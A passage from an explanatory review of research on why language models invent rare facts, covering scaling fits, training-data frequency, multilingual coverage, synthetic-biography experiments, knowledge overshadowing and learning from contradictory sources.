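quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. *P* has to be in billions because the full parameter count would give every model a nearly perfect score on every topic, contrary to the results.

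Take a model with 8 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, with about 1.2 million works. The sum in brackets is 1.48 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 6.08 − 5.19, or about −1.06, which gives a quality of 0.26. The same calculation for other sizes, and for a topic with only 32 works, gives these values:

| Topic | Works (*S*) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,200,000 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
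| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

This helps settle the disagreement about scale. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, the predicted score rises by about 0.3 on the common topic and about 0.1 on the rare one. Someone who tested only models in this range could easily conclude that scale doesn't help with rare facts, when those facts are still on the flat lower part of the curve. PopQA is a different task, so this is only a plausible explanation.

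The formula also gives the number of works a topic needs before the predicted quality reaches 0.5. This number is about 800 for a model with 405 billion parameters, about 220,000 for one with 70 billion, and about 240 million for one with 8 billion, which is far more than any topic in the study has.

Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and adding frequency raises this to 60%. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 over all topics, while Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05. Smith and colleagues report fits of 74 to 94% within single families of models, but each fit is based on only three to six models.

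Smith and colleagues chose this form of curve because of a theory called superposition. In this theory, a model has to represent more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the representations overlap and recalling one fact picks up interference from others. Random directions overlap less when there are more dimensions, so a larger model has less interference, and a fact mentioned more often has a stronger signal. The results fit this account but, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, don't rule out others.

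#### At the two ends of the curve

Models at the bottom of the curve fill in a template instead of recalling references. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, 22 of them verifiable. Eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's 1971 book *Polyarchy*, listed with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared as an author in all 24 topics. These models seem to fill gaps with the most common answer, as in the earlier example of the French peasant.

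DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, had the highest average score in the study, 0.847. Across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between its score and topic frequency was only 0.02, against a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. The gap between its scores on climate change (0.90) and rural dropout prevention (0.43) therefore exaggerates its dependence on frequency. A topic with only 32 matching works also leaves few correct answers for a model asked to list ten.

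Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, although the rounded constants in their paper give about 33 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier projected from BLOOM models that matching human accuracy on Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take 10¹⁸ parameters, 20,000 times as many as 50 trillion. The tasks and targets differ, but a gap that wide is a good reason not to rely on either number.

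### What a citation count measures

Citation counts let researchers test single papers instead of whole topics. Smith and colleagues took the references that models had recalled correctly and looked up how often other works cited them. Small models mostly recalled famous papers, while larger ones also recalled less cited work. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B, and 806 and 589 for two versions of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Across ten models, the median fell by more than half for each tenfold increase in model size.

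Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, checked each bibliographic field separately in the 100 GPT-4.1 references described earlier. Overall accuracy began to climb at around 90 citations. The model got titles and first authors right for papers with fairly few citations, but got journals, volumes and page numbers right only for papers with many more.

*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) found no statistically significant difference in citation counts between computational linguistics papers that drew hallucinated answers and those that didn't. This held in all nine languages tested, after correcting for multiple comparisons. The study used 100 questions per language, and annotators checked more than 7,000 answers from 16 models.

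The kind of question mattered more. Models gave hallucinated answers to 92 of 121 questions that asked for a quantity, but to only 14 of 40 yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no questions are much easier to get right by luck, which may fully explain the difference.

I see three reasons why the CAP result differs from the others, and the most important is what the models had to supply.

The prompts gave each paper's title and authors and asked about its contents. Works that cite a paper rarely repeat details such as how many languages an experiment covered, so a high citation count can help a model write a correct reference without helping it describe the paper. The sample was also narrow, because all 293 papers had won awards. No model had more than 13 billion parameters, a size at which recall is poor even for well-covered topics. The CAP result therefore limits what citation counts can be used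 to measure, but it doesn't overturn the evidence about references.

### Coverage by country and language

If frequency matters, models should do worse on countries and languages that appear less in their training text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They asked OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public, for 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages, and counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer as written in that language. The share of facts the model recalled rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the count (a correlation of 0.93).

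Document counts predicted the recall of individual facts less reliably. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated recalled facts from the rest. This cutoff sorted 82% of facts correctly in English but only 60% in Spanish. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts that fell below the cutoff. Many such facts were common in English, and the model seems to have transferred them from English, mostly where the answer was a name. The counts are also imprecise for languages that share an alphabet, since "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French.

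The newest comparison, *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, November 2026), separates the language of a question from the country it concerns. It asked eight models 100 questions about official statistics, such as fertility rates. The questions were about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, each time in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. The average percentages of correct answers were as follows.

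| Country in the question | Asked in English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

The country a question was about affected scores more than the language it was asked in. In English, the gap between Nigeria and the other two countries was about 30 points, while switching from English to Yoruba lowered scores on Nigerian questions by 9 points. Letting models answer Nigerian-language questions in English changed the average score by less than 2 points, so the low scores were not caused by difficulty writing the answer.

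Afolabi and colleagues argue that online prominence can't explain the gap, because the United States is far more present online than the United Kingdom but scored about the same. That doesn't follow if extra text stops helping beyond some point, as it does at the top of Smith and colleagues' curve, because both countries may be past that point.

Timing is also a problem, because some of the models may have finished training before the source of most of the Nigerian answers was widely available. That source, a report on the Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024, was published in 2025 and supplied 81 of the 100 answers. Afolabi and colleagues reply that models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, answering 9.2% correctly, but only three questions drew on that census.

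They also tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 95.8% of questions on culture and 97.7% on politics, but only 26.0% on statistics. The culture questions covered well-known things such as landmarks. In a study of everyday culture cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, models correctly answered 79% of questions about the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

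Similar differences exist within one country. *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, reports that models did better on the capital region and on national matters than on other regions, with the same ordering in three model families. The pattern is weaker in *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning. Eight of nine models were more accurate on high-income than low-income regions, but by less than 6 points, and most did best on a middle-income group. The supporting texts for high-income regions were also longer, so familiarity may not be the cause.

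Language models may fabricate more, as well as be less accurate, in languages with less text online. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) compared five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found the highest hallucination rates in Icelandic, where up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained a hallucination. The classifiers used to detect hallucinations were trained on artificial errors and may themselves be less reliable in Icelandic.

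### Frequency and the things that go with it

Rare facts differ from common ones in more than how often they are mentioned. The Nigerian statistics are public, but they are in tables in PDF reports, and Afolabi and colleagues suspect that this format matters more than whether the figures are online. They cite an earlier test on US counties, where models answered 56.8% of narrative questions correctly but under 15.5% of numerical ones. Models recall numbers poorly even for places with plenty of coverage, so the kind of fact tested could explain part of the gap between countries.

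In Smith and colleagues' data, the number of works on a topic reflects both how often the topic appeared in the training data and how many correct references there are to list. Larger models also tend to be newer and to have better training data, so the effect of size may be partly due to those differences.

Counting documents directly removes the need for a proxy, but the counts include false matches. They can also miss documents that word the fact differently, a problem *LMEnt* (2025) warns of in string searches. These errors are probably not random, because a famous person has more nicknames and passing mentions than an obscure one. They therefore may not simply make the link between frequency and accuracy look weaker than it is, as random errors would.

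Most of these studies measure accuracy, which is not quite the same as fabrication. Afolabi and colleagues told models to reply with only the answer and marked refusals as wrong. A model that could say "I don't know" might score just as low on rare facts while fabricating far fewer answers.

Frequency is still a plausible cause. The deletion experiment and the near-zero accuracy on questions that the training text never answered are both consistent with the correlations. But to measure the effect of frequency alone, researchers have to control how often a model sees each fact, as they did in retraining experiments in 2026.

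## Training models on invented facts: how rare ones are lost and popular ones take their place

Researchers can control how often a model is trained on a fact by inventing the fact. They write a program that makes up thousands of people, gives each one a random birthplace, employer and so on, and produces short biographies. They train a new model only on these biographies, so they know how many times it was trained on each fact and in what words. Every statement in the training text is true by definition, so a false answer can't be a copied error.

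Because the details are random, a model also can't infer them. An invented name, unlike many real ones, gives no hint of a country, so a model that does much better than chance must have learned the facts.

### How many readings a fact needs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained models on biographies of this kind, fine-tuned them on questions about some of the people, and tested them on questions about the rest. When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the text but rarely answer questions about it. They did far better when each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order.

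A likely reason is that a single wording lets the model predict each detail from the words just before it. It can learn to produce a woman's employer after her birthplace, university and major without linking the employer to her name, but a question supplies only the name. If the sentence order varies, the name is the only reliable clue. Singletons are at a double disadvantage because a fact in one document is read once and in one wording. Duplicating the document would add readings but no new wordings.

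Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, measured how much a model can store. They worked out how many bits it would take to record all the invented details, and used the model's loss to estimate how many of those bits it had learned. Models of many sizes stored about two bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit per parameter after 100 times.

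At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, enough for roughly 1.6 billion birthdays at 8.5 bits each, not counting the names. For rare facts, too few exposures may therefore be a bigger problem than too little room. A birthday that appears in three documents is far below even 100 exposures. But these experiments don't show how much room a real model has left for birthdays after storing everything else.

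### Learning the pattern before the people

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) adapts the biographies to track learning during training. Each invented person has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. To write a biography, a program picks a sentence template for each attribute, fills in the details and puts the six sentences in random order. James Frida Zhu, for example, "is a native of Shanghai" and "holds a degree in Statistics".

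The name always comes before the detail, so the probability the model gives to "Shanghai" at that point measures what it has learned about Zhu. For each person, Zucchet and colleagues tested the model only on templates they had kept out of training, so memorising a sentence about Zhu would not help.

They compared the model's loss with that of an ideal guesser that uses only the overall frequency of each answer. If there were 200 equally common birthplaces, this guesser would give each one a probability of 1/200, and its loss would be ln 200, or about 5.3. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

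The standard model in these experiments had 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent its vocabulary. It learned in three phases. Very early in training, it learned how common each answer was, and its loss fell to that of the ideal guesser. The loss then plateaued, and during this phase the model predicted the same distribution of birthplaces for everybody. It started to link people to their own details only after the plateau.

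The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. One statistical explanation is that a model has to read several biographies of the same person before there is evidence that the details go with the name.

The researchers also found a mechanical explanation in attention, the part of the model that brings information from earlier words to the point of prediction. To recall where Zhu was born, the model has to combine the three parts of the name, use the result to retrieve the details stored in other layers, and then select the birthplace. During the plateau, attention to the name gradually increased. Until attention links the name to the prediction, an error in predicting "Shanghai" does little to adjust the weights that respond to "James Frida Zhu".

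Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training one model and saving its attention patterns at several stages. They then trained a second model from scratch, using the saved patterns in place of its own. The second model had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the first model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from very early in training than with untrained ones, probably because the first model at that stage attended to words like "native of" rather than to names.

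#### Common people help at first

The researchers next made some people more common than others. The frequencies followed a power law with exponent α. At α = 0 everyone is equally common, and at α = 1 the frequencies fall off as in the idealised long tail described earlier.

In runs of 16,000 training steps, the plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. Frequent biographies of a few people help the model develop its recall mechanism, which then works for everyone else. After the plateau, though, an uneven distribution slows learning, because the model takes longest to learn about the rarest people. The best distribution was more uneven when there were more people or training was shorter.

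Training the model first on a small group of people and then on everyone equally worked better than any fixed distribution. Allen-Zhu and Li had similarly found that extra biographies of "celebrities" helped models learn about people who had only one biography. Popular facts can therefore make rare ones easier to learn, at least when their wording doesn't lead the model to confuse the two.

#### Confident answers about strangers

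Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on invented people who were not in its training text. The best response to a new name is the ideal guesser's spread of probabilities, and the model came close to this during the plateau. But as soon as it began to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about the unseen people. It was less confident overall about them than about people in its training text, so its probabilities still helped to show which names were new.

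This overconfidence may not add many errors, because even a calibrated guess about a stranger's birthday is nearly always wrong. It mainly makes the errors harder to detect. DeepSeek-V3 gave different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which was a sign of guessing, but a model with most of its probability on one wrong date would usually repeat that date.

The finding is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary training keeps miscalibration small. Their measure covers prompts distributed like the training text, which contained no biographies of these strangers. Training can therefore remove overconfidence about people in the data without removing it for people outside the data.

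When the researchers later trained the finished model on biographies of new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial loss. Attention patterns hardly changed during this period, and a simple network without attention behaved similarly, so the new facts seem to have disrupted the stored details themselves. Real training is less abrupt, but a model could lose a fact this way if it appeared only once in the training data.

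The three phases appeared across a range of model sizes and settings, but always with the same kind of text. Each biography states all six facts in short, clear sentences, and the models were trained on no other subject. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that models trained on natural text go through similar plateaus. It is also unclear whether a much larger model, trained on many real people with guessable details, would become as overconfident about people missing from its training data.

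### When a common fact replaces a rare one

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of statements that share most of their wording but have different answers. If one statement is much more common in the training data, a model given the wording of the rare one often produces the common one's answer, an effect they call *overshadowing*. The model can therefore produce a falsehood even when its training text contains no errors. Experiments on invented people with unique names can't show this effect, because no two subjects share a name or description.

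Suppose the training text contains "the composer John Williams was born in New York" 1,000 times and "the guitarist John Williams was born in Melbourne" ten times. The *imbalance ratio* is 100 to 1. A model that ignored the words "composer" and "guitarist" would give New York a 99% probability (1,000/1,010) of being the birthplace of either man.

Ignoring the profession would raise this model's training loss very little. Its average loss on the birthplace would be about 0.06, compared with zero for a model that always used the profession correctly. If the text mentioned the composer's birthplace only 20 times, the ratio would be 2 to 1 and the average loss would be 0.64. Learning to tell the two men apart would then reduce the loss by more than ten times as much.

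Zhang and colleagues measure overshadowing with a *relative hallucination rate*, which is the share of rare prompts that get the common answer divided by the share of common prompts that get it. If a model answered "New York" to 57% of prompts about the guitarist and 95% of those about the composer, the rate would be 60%. The division adjusts for models that haven't fully learned the common fact.

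They fine-tuned several models on invented statements at four imbalance ratios. The relative hallucination rates for two of the models were as follows.

| Question | Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did this event happen? | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| When did this event happen? | Pythia, 410 million | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
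| Where did this event happen? | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Where did this event happen? | Pythia, 410 million | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

The rare statements were in the training data, so these errors were not caused by missing facts. The same team found that weight decay, a standard technique for helping models generalise, increased the error rate further. They interpret overshadowing as overgeneralisation, in which the model extends a common pattern to cases where it doesn't apply.

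#### The log-linear law

In a second paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, which let them vary one factor at a time. The hallucination rate *R* rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each factor:

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀), *R* = β log(*L*/*L*₀), *R* = γ log(*S*/*S*₀)

*P* is the imbalance ratio and *S* is the model's size. *L* is the relative length, the number of tokens in the whole prompt divided by the number in its distinguishing part. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Each doubling of the imbalance ratio therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the rate.

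If each word counts as one token, "The guitarist John Williams was born in" has seven tokens and only "guitarist" distinguishes the two men, so *L* is 7. A longer prompt with the same single distinguishing word would have a higher *L*, and the law predicts more errors. In an example from the paper, a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un because "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

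The law can't hold at every ratio, because a rate can't exceed 100%. On random tokens in the 2024 experiments, Llama 2 reached that limit at a ratio of 100:1. Some of the natural-language results also depart from the law. For questions about when an event happened, Llama 2's rate rose by about 4 points per doubling between 10:1 and 25:1, and by about 12 points between 50:1 and 100:1. Its results on places fit the law much better. The evidence that greater imbalance causes more errors is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

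The effect of model size is less certain. Both papers report that larger models overshadow more, but the 2024 comparison mixes models from different developers. Within the Pythia family, the average rate on random tokens rose only slightly, from 77.3% for the model with 160 million parameters to 82.1% for the one with 2.8 billion, which is more than 17 times as large. The three sizes in between had rates between 78 and 79%.

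The idea that larger models swap similar facts more often also seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models did better on references, even for rare topics. Both results could be right if larger models make fewer errors overall but a larger share of those errors are swaps. Neither team measured both the overall error rate and the share of swaps in the same models, and Zhang and colleagues tested nothing larger than 13 billion parameters.

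#### Overshadowing in an ordinary model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect outside artificial data by questioning OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the answers included Fei-Fei Li but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In the training text, they counted 431 mentions of the common combination and none of the rare one. The zero is probably an undercount, because the model named Li correctly. If the zero were accurate, a coverage gap would explain the error just as well as overshadowing does.

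Another question asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and the model answered Albert Einstein. The counts were 11,365 for the affirmative and 7,265 for the negative, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. Popularity is unlikely to fully explain an error at such a low ratio. Language models often ignore the word "not", including when researchers have controlled the training data.

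#### A fix at the moment of answering

Zhang and colleagues propose CoDA, a method for reducing overshadowing without retraining. It hides part of the prompt and compares the model's predictions with and without that part. If hiding a word such as "guitarist" hardly changes the probabilities, the word may be overshadowed. CoDA then penalises answers the model would favour even without the hidden word.

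Suppose the full prompt gives New York a probability of 60% and Melbourne 30%, while the prompt without "guitarist" gives them 95% and 2%. Adding "guitarist" makes Melbourne 15 times as likely and New York less likely. Comparing these changes would favour Melbourne, although New York is still more likely under the full prompt.

CoDA improved factuality by 27.9% on the team's own overshadowing test, 13.1% on MemoTrap and 18.3% on NQ-Swap. On MemoTrap, models must end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word given in the prompt, so success there doesn't show that CoDA can recover a rare fact from a model's weights. It can do that only if the trained model still gives the right answer some probability, and it can't supply facts that were missing from the training data.

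### When words that appear together pass for a fact

A model can also give the right answer without having learned the relation that makes it right. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) distinguishes a fact from *co-occurrence*, the tendency of words to appear near each other. A model that has learned only that "Paris" often appears near "France" and "capital" will correctly name the French capital. But relying on co-occurrence can also produce errors, and the paper cites earlier work in which models named Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does.

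Zhang, Li and Wu tested the difference with invented countries, cities and animals. In one set of facts, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They fine-tuned existing models on plain statements of these facts, each worded in ten ways, and compared two pairs of probabilities.

After "The capital city of Andoria is", the models gave Copperton, the right answer, a much higher probability than another city. But they gave Copperton nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". They had learned to produce "Copperton" after "Andoria" and "capital", whether or not the sentence made sense.

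The researchers also wrote texts that conveyed each fact indirectly. One illustration, which uses real places, gives London, Paris and Rome the colours red, green and blue, then states that the capital of France is green. The model can't learn that Paris is the capital from co-occurrence alone, because Paris appears with France no more often than the other cities do.

Llama 3 8B answered simple questions perfectly after either kind of training. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 58.2% after training on plain statements and 98.8% after training on indirect ones. On questions that combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, it scored 38.8% and 92.5%. The much larger Llama 3 70B also did poorly on these tasks after training on plain statements.

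This experiment used fine-tuning on a few dozen facts, and a model may learn differently from varied text during its main training. Zhang, Li and Wu suggest that models learn common facts properly because those facts appear in enough different forms. Rare facts appear in fewer forms, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with single wordings also indicate that this is a disadvantage. A model may learn little about a rare fact beyond which words occur together, and it can then easily give the most frequent neighbouring word instead of the correct one.

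### Removing facts from real text

If co-occurrence were all that mattered, a model should be unable to answer when no training sentence contains both the subject and the answer. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, tested eight small models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, that they had trained on Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that named both parts of each fact and fitted this curve to the models' accuracy:

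probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88/(1 + *x*)^α

Here *x* is the number of matching sentences, and α measures how efficiently a model learns from them. For the best model, α was 0.12, so the formula gives an accuracy of 34% at 10 sentences, 49% at 100 and 62% at 1,000. Measured accuracy rose more steeply for common facts, and this model answered 85.4% of questions correctly when the fact had at least 1,024 matching sentences.

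At zero sentences, the curve still gives 12%. Christoph and colleagues offer two explanations. First, their crude matching misses sentences like "She was born in Lyon", which lacks the woman's name. Second, models can make educated guesses from related facts, which is easier here because they choose from a list of possible answers. Both explanations are plausible, but the counts can't distinguish between them.

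Larger models did better on the less common facts, but size made little consistent difference on the most common ones. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' results on references and is another reason to doubt that larger models are generally worse with rare facts.

#### Rewriting part of a model's training

For their 2022 retraining run, Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents from a whole training set. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues made smaller and more precise changes in *Rewriting History* (2025; journal version 2026). They started from saved versions of OLMo 2, an open model with public training text, and repeated short stretches of its training with altered documents.

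They chose facts that the model first answered correctly at the end of a stretch and kept answering correctly afterwards. In one version of the stretch, they replaced every document that named both the subject and the answer (0.5 to 4.7% of the documents). In a broader version, they replaced every document that named either one (17.3 to 43.7%). They did this for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and repeated each run five times.

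Replacing the documents that contained both names lowered accuracy, but it remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that contained either name stopped the model from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so a general decline in the model can't explain the result.

Documents that mention only France or only Paris therefore seem to help the model learn that Paris is the capital of France, some perhaps through a chain of related facts. But the model had already been trained on other documents before the altered stretch began, and some of these probably mentioned both. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier text could explain the facts that survived. When they moved relevant documents to an earlier stretch, the model learned many, but not all, of the facts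 sooner.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, avoided the problem of earlier text by training small models from scratch. They first trained a model on Wikipedia and identified the facts it had learned. They then removed every sentence that named both parts of one of those facts, along with many that named only one part, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts with at least ten matching sentences fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

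That small drop is the net result of much larger changes. The first model had learned about 660 of these facts, and the second failed on 261 of them, or roughly 40%. To end up with only a small drop, the second model must have gained about 160 facts that the first got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced competition. For example, with fewer sentences about Warsaw in the training text, the model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital. This looks like overshadowing in reverse, although each model was trained only once, so some facts may have changed by chance.

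The roughly 400 facts that survived are harder to explain. The filter probably missed some sentences with nicknames or pronouns, and it kept sentences that mentioned only a very common name like France. The model may also have picked some correct answers from the list without having learned the facts. Deleting the sentences that appear to state a fact doesn't reliably remove it from the model.

#### Training without names

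Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed names throughout the training text instead of targeting particular facts. A program replaced the names of people, places and other things with labels such as PERSON184, using the same label for a repeated name within a document but not across documents. It missed an estimated 10 to 13% of names. For each model trained on this text, the researchers trained another of the same design on the original text.

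Without a supporting passage, the largest ordinary model (3 billion parameters) correctly answered 40.3% of questions on LAMA, a test of simple facts, while the version trained without names correctly answered 3.8%. On SQuAD, the figures were 39.7% and 1.9%.

This collapse is weaker evidence than it appears, because the program also replaced the names in the test questions. Nobody can say where PERSON1 was born without knowing who PERSON1 is, so the second model would have failed even if it had learned the facts. The experiment confirms that names connect questions to stored facts, but it can't show how many mentions a model needs.

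The results with search are more informative about fabrication. In one test, models with 1.7 billion parameters could search Wikipedia before answering trivia questions from TriviaQA. The ordinary model gave answers that the evidence didn't support 18.7% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model trained without names. The ordinary model also searched less often, in 38% of cases against 49%, which may account for part of the difference. In Cohen and colleagues' results, the model with almost no facts to recall was less likely to make one up. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that confident false answers appeared as models began to learn about individuals.

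## Training and testing models on contradictory sources

The invented biographies above rarely contradicted one another, but real training text often contains conflicting answers to the same question. Suppose 70% of the documents that state Chopin's birthday give 1 March and the other 30% give 22 February. If a model assigns 1 March a probability of *p* and 22 February the rest, its average loss on the date is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*). This is lowest, at about 0.61, when *p* is 0.7. A model that assigned 1 March a probability of 99% would have an average loss of about 1.39, because it would have a very high loss on each document that gives 22 February.

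The training objective therefore rewards *frequency matching*, which means giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the training documents. If the software picks words by a weighted random draw, it will print 22 February 30% of the time, and if it always picks the most probable word, it will never print that date. The answer won't mention a dispute either way, because each document states its own date as fact. A model can learn to mention the dispute only from documents that discuss it. Frequency matching also doesn't depend on which date is right, so if most documents copied a mistake, the model would usually repeat it.

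Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, observed something close to frequency matching in four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They continued the models' training on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the training data included two biographies that disagreed about a university or an employer. When completing a sentence with the disputed detail, the models gave the second version for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people. The two versions had nearly equal probabilities, between 34% and 43% each.

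### Clues about the source

A model can do better than match overall frequencies if earlier text in a document helps predict which answer follows. If newspapers always gave 1 March and novels always gave 22 February, the model could predict the date from the style of the text. This does not determine which date it will give when somebody asks a plain question.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,000 invented people. They made up two versions of each person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. Five biographies in one style gave the first version, and five in a different style gave the second. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of each version. Each score below is the percentage of comparisons in which the first version was more probable, so a model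 with no preference would score about 50%.

| Versions compared | Score for the first version |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The model favoured formal text over informal text and correct spelling over poor spelling. The effect was uneven, with correct spelling scoring 74.5% on birth dates but 48.1% on majors. Newspapers still scored 64.8% against novels when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching the style of the statements. Newspapers also scored higher than social media in Pythia-6.9B (77.3%) and in two Chinese models tested in Chinese (57.2% and 60.1%).

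Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they began biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers belonged to two groups that contradicted each other about every person. For some people, the researchers added unlabelled biographies that supported one group or the other. When both groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference. When most of the added biographies supported one group, the model also favoured that group's claims about other people, for whom it had just one biography from each group. The same happened when the labels differed only in whether a volume number was below or above 1,000.

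This kind of training could also undo the model's existing preferences. With balanced support, the model no longer favored newspapers over novels, and when the support agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, it favored the novels. In these experiments, a source gained influence by agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority was right. A mistake repeated in most documents could therefore increase the influence of the sources that repeat it.

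#### Reliable and unreliable tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) separated learning about a source from learning its claims. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on definitions of these aliases, together with questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

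In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, each marked with one of the two tags, without any questions about them. It later answered questions about these aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how much the model learned from each kind of definition. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it became noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

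In another version, the tags were not always accurate guides to whether a definition was true. When they were accurate 95% of the time, false definitions with the mostly reliable tag influenced the model more than true definitions with the mostly unreliable one. A source that is usually right could therefore pass on its occasional errors effectively.

One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to treat the reliable tag as a sign of accuracy. The second stage included a third tag that was new to the model, and on direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", the model did better with this tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this. The first stage may mainly have taught the model to learn less from text with the unreliable tag, but then it should have done about equally well with the other two tags. When the researchers combined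 the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

More realistic signs of credibility had little effect in *Believe It or Not* (2025), which trained models on invented documents supporting a false fact. Some versions of the documents cited well-known people and institutions, some cited invented ones, and some cited none. The models learned the false fact about equally well in each case, but somewhat less well when the documents used lay rather than technical language. These documents all supported the same claim, while Li and colleagues used sources that contradicted each other, so credibility may matter more when sources disagree.

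### Whether the correct answer has an advantage

Models trained on contradictory text often seem to favour the correct answer even when the wrong one is equally common. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows that the usual way of measuring this preference exaggerates it.

Suppose a training set gives each maths problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong answer chosen at random from ten possibilities. A model might learn to solve the problems without memorising which wrong answer appeared with which problem. To match the frequencies in training, it would give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of the ten wrong answers 5%. A pairwise test that compares the correct answer only with the wrong answer used in training would favour the correct answer every time, by 50% to 5%, even though the ten wrong answers together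 are as probable as the correct one.

Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share of the correct answer = *P*(correct) ÷ (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(wrong answer) over all possible wrong answers)

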